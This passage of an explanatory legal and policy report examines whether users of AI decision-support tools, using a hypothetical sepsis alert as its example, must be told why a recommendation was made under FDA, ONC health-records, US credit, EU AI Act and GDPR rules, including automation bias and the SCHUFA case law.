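# Explainability requirements for AI decision support: must users be told why a system recommends an action?

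## What does it mean to tell a user why a system recommends something?

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks actions, or scores a case, for a person who makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to flag patients who may need treatment, lenders use them to score loan applicants, and aircraft carry them to advise pilots. The person who receives the recommendation and acts on it is the user (or operator). An explainability requirement obliges whoever supplies or runs the system to explain to someone why it made its recommendation.

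Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the term "explainable AI" back half a century to expert systems. Those programs mostly applied rules written by people, so a user could in principle look up the rule behind a recommendation. Machine learning instead fits a model to past records, and the model may combine so many measurements that nobody can state how it works as a rule. The user then sees a recommendation but not the reasons for it.

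### A sepsis alert

This section uses sepsis as its example throughout. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an abnormal response to infection. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* adopt this international consensus definition. The guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international effort to improve sepsis care, class sepsis as an emergency and warn doctors against ruling it in or out on any single test. They recommend giving antimicrobial drugs immediately when sepsis is probable, ideally within an hour of recognition. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they suggest investigating rapidly first and giving the drugs within three hours if the concern persists. When infection is unlikely and there is no shock, they suggest withholding the drugs and watching the patient closely. The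 panel rates the evidence behind all these timings as of very low certainty. The doctor therefore has to judge quickly how likely infection is.

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At three in the morning, software that reads her electronic record alerts the doctor on duty to suspected sepsis and recommends starting treatment. The doctor has not seen her yet. Her pulse is fast and her blood pressure is falling, which is consistent with an infection but also with bleeding inside the abdomen.

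People who use a system form some theory of how it works, whether or not anyone explains it to them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at an American community hospital who worked with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When TREWS raises a sepsis alert, the doctor can confirm sepsis, pause the alert until more information arrives, or dismiss it, which overrides the recommendation. The hospital's previous alert followed a fixed rule, and fired whenever a patient met at least two criteria for body-wide inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. TREWS instead learned its indicators of risk from data, but some of the clinicians assumed that it too checked measurements against set thresholds.

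### Who is asking

The duty doctor wants to know whether to start treatment in the next few minutes. A month later, the patient, who is the affected person (the one the decision is about), or her family may ask why the same alert led to strong antibiotics while a bleed went unnoticed, and they may wish to complain. A developer or auditor wants to find out whether the software makes systematic errors, such as treating every post-operative pulse as a sign of infection.

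Liao and Varshney's longer list of audiences separates developers from regulators and adds the managers who decide whether to buy, but the purposes are much the same: to make an informed decision, to contest one, to debug or audit. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formal, rigorous documentation that regulators and auditors may need can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. A hospital could give an inspector several hundred pages of validation records that satisfy him completely but are no use to the doctor on the night shift. A requirement that a system be "explainable" therefore means little unless it specifies who should receive the explanation. Legal duties differ on this point, with some protecting the affected person and others addressing the professional. The main concern here is the user.

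### Reasons for the case and facts about the system

A case-level explanation is an account of why the system made a particular recommendation. System-level information describes the system as a whole, including its purpose, training data, tested accuracy and known limits. In ordinary talk, people use "explanation" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

For the woman on the surgical ward, system-level information might read (all figures here are invented): "This software screens adult inpatients for sepsis. It learned from the records of four hospitals and caught 80 of every 100 cases in testing." The case-level explanation might read: "The alert fired mainly because her lactate doubled in six hours while her blood pressure fell." (Blood lactate tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen.) The system-level information would be the same for every patient on the ward, while the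 case-level explanation is about her and gives the doctor something to check. The doctor could repeat the lactate test, or look at the surgical drain and find it full of blood, which would account for both changes without any infection.

Users want to know both how a system works in general and why it produced a particular output, but at different times. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who needs an overview of a risk-assessment tool while learning to use it, and who wants its reasoning about a particular patient when deciding on treatment. In earlier work, Liao and her collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications and collected more than 50 questions that users ask. Several of their nine categories of questions concern a single output, including why the system made this prediction, why it didn't make another, and what would change it. Others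 concern the system's general logic, its accuracy, its training data and the proper use of its output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, makes a similar distinction in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how developers built and validated the software, and separately recommends that the output give the doctor relevant information about the patient, including any missing or corrupted input.

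TREWS gave a modest explanation for each case. Its page listed the measurements used by the model, with their values, and starred those that most affected the predicted risk. The developers measured each value's effect by replacing it with the population average and recording how much the predicted risk changed. A starred measurement therefore had a large effect on the score, but it may not be what is making the patient ill.

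A confidence score such as "Estimated probability of sepsis: 72%" can pass for a case-level explanation because it concerns this patient, but it gives no reason, and the doctor cannot check it at the bedside. The figure may also mislead. A model is well calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it assigns 72%, about 72 in every 100 have sepsis. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, notes that a model may separate high-risk from low-risk patients reasonably well and still misstate the risk. Only the system's results from many patients can show whether the 72% is believable.

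### How often it is right, and whether it is right now

Continuous quality checks supply such results by repeatedly measuring, after deployment, how well a system's outputs match what turns out to be correct. A hospital might compare each month's sepsis alerts with the final diagnoses to calculate the share of sepsis cases that the system flagged (its sensitivity) and the share of alerts that were correct (its positive predictive value).

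Measurement of this kind can expose faults that no single alert would reveal. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals installed, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that this figure dropped to 63% when researchers excluded data from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to detect the doctors' suspicion, which is of little use to a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent validation of the same model that found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

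TREWS did much better. Across five hospitals and two years of data, it had a sensitivity of 82%, and 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated turned out to be sepsis. But the doctor on the surgical ward can't tell from the second figure whether this woman's alert is one of the 38 in a hundred that are right or one of the 62 that are not. The user wants to know whether the system is right in this case, and quality checks only measure how often it is right.

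The gap remains as systems improve, although it matters in fewer cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that confidently but wrongly predicts low risk for a patient unlike those it learned from. A busy clinician does not question the prediction, and one such error would barely change a monthly average.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

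That busy clinician illustrates automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* discusses hiring software and quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice, as when the doctor gives the bleeding woman antibiotics and looks no further. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because no prompt came, as when a patient in the next bay develops sepsis, the software issues no alert, and nobody examines him. An explanation attached to an alert can help only with errors of commission, because in an error of omission there is no alert to explain.

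Both errors occur in experiments. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. More troubling, when the software failed to issue an alert it should have issued, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without decision support. This fits the observation by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, that most research found an overall improvement in performance from decision support but often overlooked the new errors it introduced.

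Expertise only partly protects users from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the wrong ones, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these figures show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, but they do not predict error rates with a product in daily use. Sepsis is urgent by definition, and the FDA adds that automation bias grows when action is urgent because the user has too little time to consider other information.

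Users can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Mirugwe reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, but the model raised so many false alarms that it is hard to say how much of this was neglect and how much was good judgment. The rate of compliance alone does not show whether people are using a system well. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. They also distinguish appropriate reliance from agreement. A doctor who accepts every recommendation from an accurate system will usually be right, but will not have shown any ability to tell good advice from bad.

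*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the distinction needs two measurements. The AI advice in this experiment was correct in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials. That overall rate does not show how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and about 39% of the wrong advice. Rejecting advice at random at the same overall rate would have given 30.5% for both, so participants did discriminate, but not by much.

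### The dispute

Some believe that a well-tested system need not give reasons. In their view, if testing shows that a sepsis alert is reliable, the doctor should treat it like a good laboratory test. Several of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed tended to agree. None of them fully understood the model, and they did not think that seeing its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They relied more on their own experience with the system, what colleagues said about it, and validation studies. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled his own. The interviews covered 20 people at one hospital where the system had been well received. Their answers help explain why they were willing to use it, but do not show whether they used it well.

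Others hold that users who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation can only obey or refuse it, without exercising judgement. The FDA's guidance comes close to this view. For software to avoid regulation as a medical device, doctors must be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they rely on their own judgement and not primarily on the software.

On either view, the doctor on the surgical ward can examine the patient. The views differ on what the doctor needs to know if the examination points to bleeding but the alert still points to sepsis. On one view, the alert's track record is enough for the doctor to weigh it against the examination findings, while on the other, the doctor also needs to know what the software relied on.

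## What must users be told under United States rules?

American rules address this question piecemeal. Medical-device law exempts some decision-support software if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations. A certification programme for electronic health records has required developers to disclose facts about their predictive tools, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026. Credit law requires lenders to give reasons to the people they refuse. None of these rules gives a doctor or a loan officer a personal right to know why a system recommended something, although each has pushed developers to provide part of that information.

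### Which software escapes device regulation

The FDA has long regulated decision-support software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress took some of the software that advises health professionals out of the definition. The FDA interprets the exemption in its guidance of January 29, 2026. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

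1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
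4. Its purpose is to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, and not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software's legal status depends heavily on the kind of data it analyses. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. The FDA also treats hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen as a pattern, but generally not vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters. Two programs that predict the same illness can therefore differ in legal status because one uses more frequent measurements.

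The criterion on recommendations allows software to offer a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Software that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment instruction normally fails this criterion. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. This policy no longer applies if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

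Software that advises patients or their carers is not exempt. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return exempt software to regulation, after notice and a comment period, if the Secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the doctor must be able to review

Only the fourth criterion concerns explanation. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers provide four things in the software or its labelling:

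- The purpose of the product, including the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for.
- The medical information that the software needs as input, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality the data must have.
- A plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. It should cover the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their own patients and where the software may perform poorly.
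- Relevant information about the individual patient, in the output itself, together with what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

Everything on this list except the patient's own details is system-level information. For the patient's details, the FDA expects more than a simple data check, as one of its examples shows. In that example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. It still fails the fourth criterion. The doctor cannot tell which information the program took from the record or the report, whether the developers kept their development and validation data separate, or how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density.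 The doctor also gets no case-level explanation of which key variables influenced the recommendation.

In one example that passes, a program uses the age and average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options, such as a scan or a breathing test. It shows the doctor the patient's average over time beside the averages of similar people in the developer's database. It also lists limitations, such as days with no step data or large swings from day to day. A doctor who knows that the patient spent two weeks in bed with a broken ankle can see that the fall in steps has nothing to do with the lungs.

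The FDA wants developers to provide adequate background information in plain language even if the software is complex or proprietary, so they cannot withhold it as a trade secret. It adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. That logic is easy to show in the examples that pass. One matches patients to the criteria in practice guidelines for kidney disease, and another ranks cancer drugs by the results of published studies and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. The developer of a machine-learned model that combines hundreds of measurements has no guideline or study to cite, but could list the measurements that most affected the score, as the makers of the TREWS sepsis alert did. This would answer the complaint about key variables in the mammogram example. It is less clear that such a list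 lets a doctor review the *basis* of the recommendation, because a doctor who knows that lactate counted heavily still can't tell whether it should have.

The FDA lets developers take any alternative approach that enables independent review, though in some cases they may need to test with users whether theirs does. The FDA also warns against information overload, and describes presenting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate. The mammogram program, for example, might show on screen the two or three findings behind its suggestion and put the breakdown of training cases behind a link.

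The fourth criterion is a test of what the software is for. It does not oblige any doctor to carry out the review.

### Explain or be regulated

If software meets the other three criteria, its developer can either explain the basis of the recommendations and stay outside device regulation, or withhold the explanation and accept regulation, which may include FDA review before the product goes on sale. In effect, Congress lets the doctor's review stand in for the regulator's. A doctor who can check the reasoning can catch a bad recommendation, so there is less need for the government to examine the software first. How well this works depends on whether doctors have the time, knowledge and inclination to check.

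The strength of the incentive depends on how burdensome regulation would otherwise be. Some devices need full premarket approval, others need only a premarket notification, and others are exempt from premarket review. The FDA also says it does not currently intend to enforce the requirements for some decision-support software that counts as a device, because of its understanding of the risks. Developers in these lighter categories gain little by explaining their software's recommendations.

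In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of its recommendations. Developers of such software therefore cannot avoid device status by explaining what it recommends. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. The software that woke the duty doctor on the surgical ward would be a device even if its alert came with a good explanation.

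This is reasonable, because somebody else should check the software if the doctor can't. But it means that explaining a recommendation can help software qualify for the exemption when the doctor has days to think, and not when time pressure makes automation bias worse. The FDA's position is also rather crude, since the sepsis guidelines allow up to three hours to investigate some possible cases, and a doctor can read a short list of influential measurements in well under a minute. The FDA could fairly reply that checking a reason takes longer than reading it, because the duty doctor would still have to go and examine the patient.

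Software that analyzes medical images also doesn't qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its output. A program that finds a suspicious nodule on a scan is still a device even if it outlines the nodule, describes it and displays similar cases. A program that works from the radiologist's written report of the same scan may qualify, because the FDA counts the report as medical information.

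The FDA wrote this guidance to clarify which software it regulates as a device, and the guidance expressly does not cover the requirements that regulated devices must meet. It does mention the labelling that device law requires. When a device needs premarket approval, the FDA reviews and approves the labelling as part of the application. For other devices, the labelling must provide adequate directions for use and any other information the law prescribes. Directions for use describe the system as a whole, so a duty to supply them does not require an explanation of why an alarm sounded for a particular patient. A doctor may therefore receive less explanation from a regulated sepsis alert than from an unregulated list of treatments for kidney disease.

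The four recommended items are not compulsory, even for software that seeks the exemption. The FDA states that the guidance does not bind the agency or the public, that it establishes no rights for anyone, and that "should" marks a recommendation. A doctor who receives no explanation therefore cannot use the guidance to demand one. The statute is binding, however, so a developer that ignores the recommendations must enable independent review in another way, or its product is a device.

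### The rise and fall of source attributes

The health-records rules work through certification instead. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Medicare payments are a large part of the reason. Providers must use certified technology to take part in a Medicare programme that raises their payments and spares them reductions, according to the National Law Review. A condition of certification therefore affects nearly every hospital in the country.

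In January 2024, ONC published a rule called HTI-1, which set transparency requirements for decision support in certified systems. For predictive tools, which learn patterns from data, it required 31 "source attributes", or facts about a tool's origin, design and testing. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association, lists many of them, including the developer, funding source, output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to disclose whether the tool used particular demographic data or data on patients' social circumstances. They had until December 31, 2024 to make all this available to end users in plain language, either displayed directly or through a drill-down or link.

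People often call such a set of facts a model card. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency*, from the California Attorney General's office, compares it to a nutrition label. The comparison fits because the source attributes described the system as a whole. The duty doctor could have used them to check whether the sepsis model had been trained on surgical patients.

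On December 29, 2025, almost a year after the developers' deadline, ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, in the trade publication TechTarget, reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes only 14 criteria. However, the National Law Review reports that ONC dropped the duties to support source attributes, to let users view and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC kept a requirement to collect feedback on decision support that follows published evidence. The changes to decision support take effect on December 28, 2026.

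The opening of ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), shows that the office's general aim is to relieve developers of burdensome and unnecessary requirements so that they have more time for what providers need. ONC gave more specific reasons for opposing the source attributes. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI. According to the National Law Review, ONC relied in the final rule on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

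Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC removed other criteria, such as the recording of family health history, on the ground that the function is already widespread and will stay available without a mandate. This argument would not fit source attributes well, because developers had been required to supply them for less than two years, which gave hospitals little time to come to expect them.

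Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to removing standardised disclosures because it shifts the work of vetting software onto them. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion in its existing form. The hospitals' position matters because they represent the buyers and users the requirement was meant to benefit. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA), which had supported HTI-1's improvements to algorithm transparency, pointed out that rural hospitals had made significant investments to comply with that rule. The California Attorney General added that providers are legally barred from discriminating among patients, and that it is harder for them to comply if they don't know how a tool's developers built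 and tested it.

Some commenters on the wider rule also feared that capabilities would return as optional extras at a higher price. According to Legal 500, ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already, and that separate charges would at least let them see the cost. That may reassure a large hospital group with lawyers to negotiate its contracts, but a small rural hospital has less power to insist on a model card.

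Developers can still publish the information, and those that want the device exemption still need to describe their data and validation in some form to satisfy the FDA. But buyers lose the common list that let them compare products and notice what a developer had left out. ONC has said that it may revisit AI oversight in later rules.

### What low use proves

If the developers are right that most clinicians never opened the source attributes, that information cannot have improved those clinicians' decisions at the bedside, and a regulator who had counted on them to read it should reconsider. The developers' claim also fits with how the TREWS clinicians relied on experience and colleagues.

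The information may still have been useful. The evidence comes from developers, who bore the cost of the requirement and stood to gain from its removal. They may well have reported accurately, but they had less than a year's experience of the finished requirement when ONC proposed to end it. No benefit had been demonstrated by then, but that may have been because nobody had yet done the study.

The design of the requirement may have kept use low. HTI-1 let developers put the attributes behind a link, and a busy doctor has little reason to leave a patient's chart to look for a description of training data. Moving the attributes to a place where doctors would more easily see them could increase use.

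"Most clinical users" is the wrong group to count if the information was mainly for the few people who choose and configure the software. The pre-HTI-5 criterion, given in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), required certified systems to let a limited set of identified users decide which decision-support tools to switch on. In an invented hospital with 500 doctors, a committee of five approves new tools. The committee reads every model card and rejects one tool because its developers tested it only on children, while none of the doctors ever opens a card. All 500 doctors would be working with safer software, even though usage records would show that 99% of potential readers ignored the information.

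Even an interested doctor might read system-level information only once. The emergency physician with a question about the patients in the TREWS studies, for example, could have found the answer in one reading of a good set of source attributes.

A better test would compare decisions at hospitals that received model cards with decisions at hospitals that did not, recording how often each group rejected a tool, restricted it to certain wards or changed its alert threshold. This test would still not evaluate explanations of individual recommendations. HTI-1 never required those, so clinicians' failure to read its disclosures is not evidence that they would ignore a reason displayed next to an alert.

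### Reasons for refusing credit

Credit law comes closer to requiring an explanation of an individual decision, but lenders owe it to the applicant. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state specific reasons. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the official commentary, which requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This explicit accuracy requirement differs from the FDA's test, which is whether a doctor can review a recommendation.

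Lenders' staff cannot meet this standard by looking at a score alone. In a hypothetical case, a model recommends refusing anyone who scores below 640. A typical approved applicant scores 700, and this applicant scores 610. Of the 90-point difference, 50 points come from his short time in his present job, 30 from high credit-card balances and 10 from a modest salary. A loan officer who sees only the 610 might look through the file, notice the modest salary and give "insufficient income" as the main reason for the refusal, although it contributed least. The applicant might then look for a better-paid job, but starting one would reset his time in the job, the factor that lowered his score most. To write an accurate notice, the officer needs an accurate breakdown of the score.

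The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied the rule to AI in its *Circular 2023-03* (2023). The bureau says such notices help prevent and identify discrimination and show consumers how to improve their credit status or correct a lender's mistakes. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons, but the bureau warned lenders that ticking one is not enough if it does not reflect the factors actually used. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) notes the bureau's concern that consumers may not expect data from outside their application or credit file to count against them. In the bureau's main example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of his profession, and a notice that cites insufficient projected income would probably be inadequate.

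Lawyers disagreed about whether the bureau was restating the law or extending it. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) finds that the passage on sample forms adheres closely to Regulation B, but that other parts, including the example about professions, signal heightened expectations for AI. *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (Mogilnicki and Stein, 2023) goes further, arguing that the circular conflicts with existing law and creates uncertainty. In the professions example, a lender could say that projected income was the factor and that the applicant's profession was only evidence for it. Under the bureau's approach, that explanation is too vague, because an applicant who is told only about his projected income cannot know that his occupation led to the denial, and so cannot dispute it.

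The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) is now labeled "Content has been archived" on the bureau's website. The label doesn't establish whether the bureau has formally withdrawn the circular, but lenders can no longer assume that it represents the bureau's current position. They are still bound by Regulation B. The regulation requires them to give specific reasons, and its commentary requires those reasons to be accurate, so a lender that uses a complex model must still get accurate reasons from it.

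The lender need not show those reasons to the loan officer before the decision. It could send them straight from the model into the refusal letter, and the officer who accepted the recommendation might never see them. An officer who also weighs something outside the model, such as an unexplained gap in the applicant's employment, has to record it, because the duty also covers what the lender considered beyond the model's score. The duty arises only when the lender refuses credit or takes other adverse action, such as lowering a limit. If the model wrongly recommends a loan the applicant cannot repay and the officer approves it, Regulation B does not require anyone to give a reason.

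## What must users and affected people be told under European rules?

European Union law gives affected people a clearer right to reasons than it gives users. The AI Act requires developers to make the output of high-risk systems interpretable to the organisations that use them, and it entitles some affected people to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, lets people ask for the logic behind automated decisions about them. Neither law explicitly requires that a doctor or loan officer be told why a system made a particular recommendation.

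### High-risk systems and the new dates

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the person or organisation that uses it professionally. On the surgical ward, the hospital is the deployer and the duty doctor is the user. A doctor who runs her own practice may be both deployer and user.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including scoring people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and triaging emergency patients. Annex I lists product-safety laws, among them the EU's medical-device regulation, and AI in products covered by those laws can be high-risk. A sepsis alert sold as a medical device would probably fall under Annex I, and a bank's credit model falls under Annex III.

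The high-risk requirements do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Osborne Clarke includes the new dates in its marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than in the original Act, and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, a year later.

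Medical devices may also face lighter requirements from that date. The amended Act allows limits on several requirements for high-risk systems, including those on interpretable output and human oversight, where product law already protects people at least as well. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must specify the systems and the limits by August 2, 2027.

Aviation is largely outside these rules. Annex III's list of critical infrastructure covers road traffic but not air traffic, and Annex I's entry for the main civil aviation regulation concerns unmanned aircraft. Even for unmanned aircraft, the Act leaves the high-risk requirements to aviation law. A duty to explain a recommendation to an airline pilot or an air traffic controller would therefore have to come from aviation law and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

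### What the provider must supply

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. Most of the required content is about the system as a whole, including its purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and known risks. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and describe its input or training data.

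A few items in the instructions relate more closely to individual recommendations. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output and include information that helps deployers interpret that output. They must also describe any technical measures that make interpretation easier.

The human overseer appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do the following:

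- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

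The article does not require the overseer to be the person who receives each recommendation. A hospital could assign oversight to a safety officer who reviews the sepsis software from an office, but that officer could hardly override an alert at night. The items on automation bias and overrides make most sense if the duty doctor is also an overseer.

### Does interpreting an output require knowing the reasons?

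Suppose the sepsis software displays only "72%, high risk". According to the instructions, the figure is the estimated probability of sepsis within twelve hours, the alert fires above 60%, and false alarms are more common after bowel surgery. (These details are invented.) The doctor can interpret the output in the sense that she knows what the number means and when to be wary of it. She still has no case-level explanation, because she isn't told that the patient's lactate produced the alert.

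The Act's wording supports the view that this could be enough. Providers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful high-risk systems have no such ability. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available" and does not require providers to create any. The legislators used the word "explanation" when they wanted to give somebody one, as they did for affected people in Article 86. Article 13 also sets the required transparency by what providers and deployers need to meet their duties in one section of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A deployer therefore cannot easily argue that Article 13 guarantees it the information it needs to answer an affected person.

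The argument for a stricter reading is that, under Article 14, a person should be able to reject an output "in any particular situation", but the instructions give her the same facts in every situation. If she does not know what the system relied on, she can compare its conclusion with her own but cannot find the error in it. A regulator might conclude that, for some systems, users cannot interpret the output properly without case-level reasons. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" permits this reading, but it also allows a provider to reply that the doctor can examine the patient and that a list of measurements would not tell her much more.

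The narrower reading seems to fit the text better. No court has chosen between the two readings, because the requirements do not apply yet. Many providers may supply some case-level explanation anyway. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the engineering practices that can help providers comply with Article 13, but that does not make them compulsory. The FDA's fourth criterion is more explicit than Articles 13 and 14 about the basis of a recommendation. Developers can avoid that criterion by accepting device regulation, while every high-risk system within the scope of the two articles will have to meet their requirements.

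### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The affected person must also have safeguards, including the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

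The SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made it less certain that these rules exclude decision support, where by definition a person decides. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

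The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, because it had made no decision. The bank might have to explain that logic but could not, because a lender generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

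Calling software "decision support" therefore does not settle its legal status. Suppose a bank buys scores from an agency, and last year 1,000 applicants fell below the cut-off. If the loan officers refused 970 of them, the case looks much like SCHUFA's. If they read the files and lent to 400, it would be hard to say that the scores decided the outcome. The Court set no percentage, and a high refusal rate could also mean that the officers checked every file and agreed with the scores. But if automation bias leads officers to stop questioning the scores, the scores may now count in law as automated decisions, with all the duties that follow.

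The judgment applies less clearly to the duty doctor's sepsis alert. It concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the Court relied partly on that arrangement. A doctor who examines the patient before treating her also contributes much more to the decision than a bank that refuses nearly everyone who scores below a threshold.

### The ten-euro phone contract

*SCHUFA* established when the right to information applies. The CJEU explained what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

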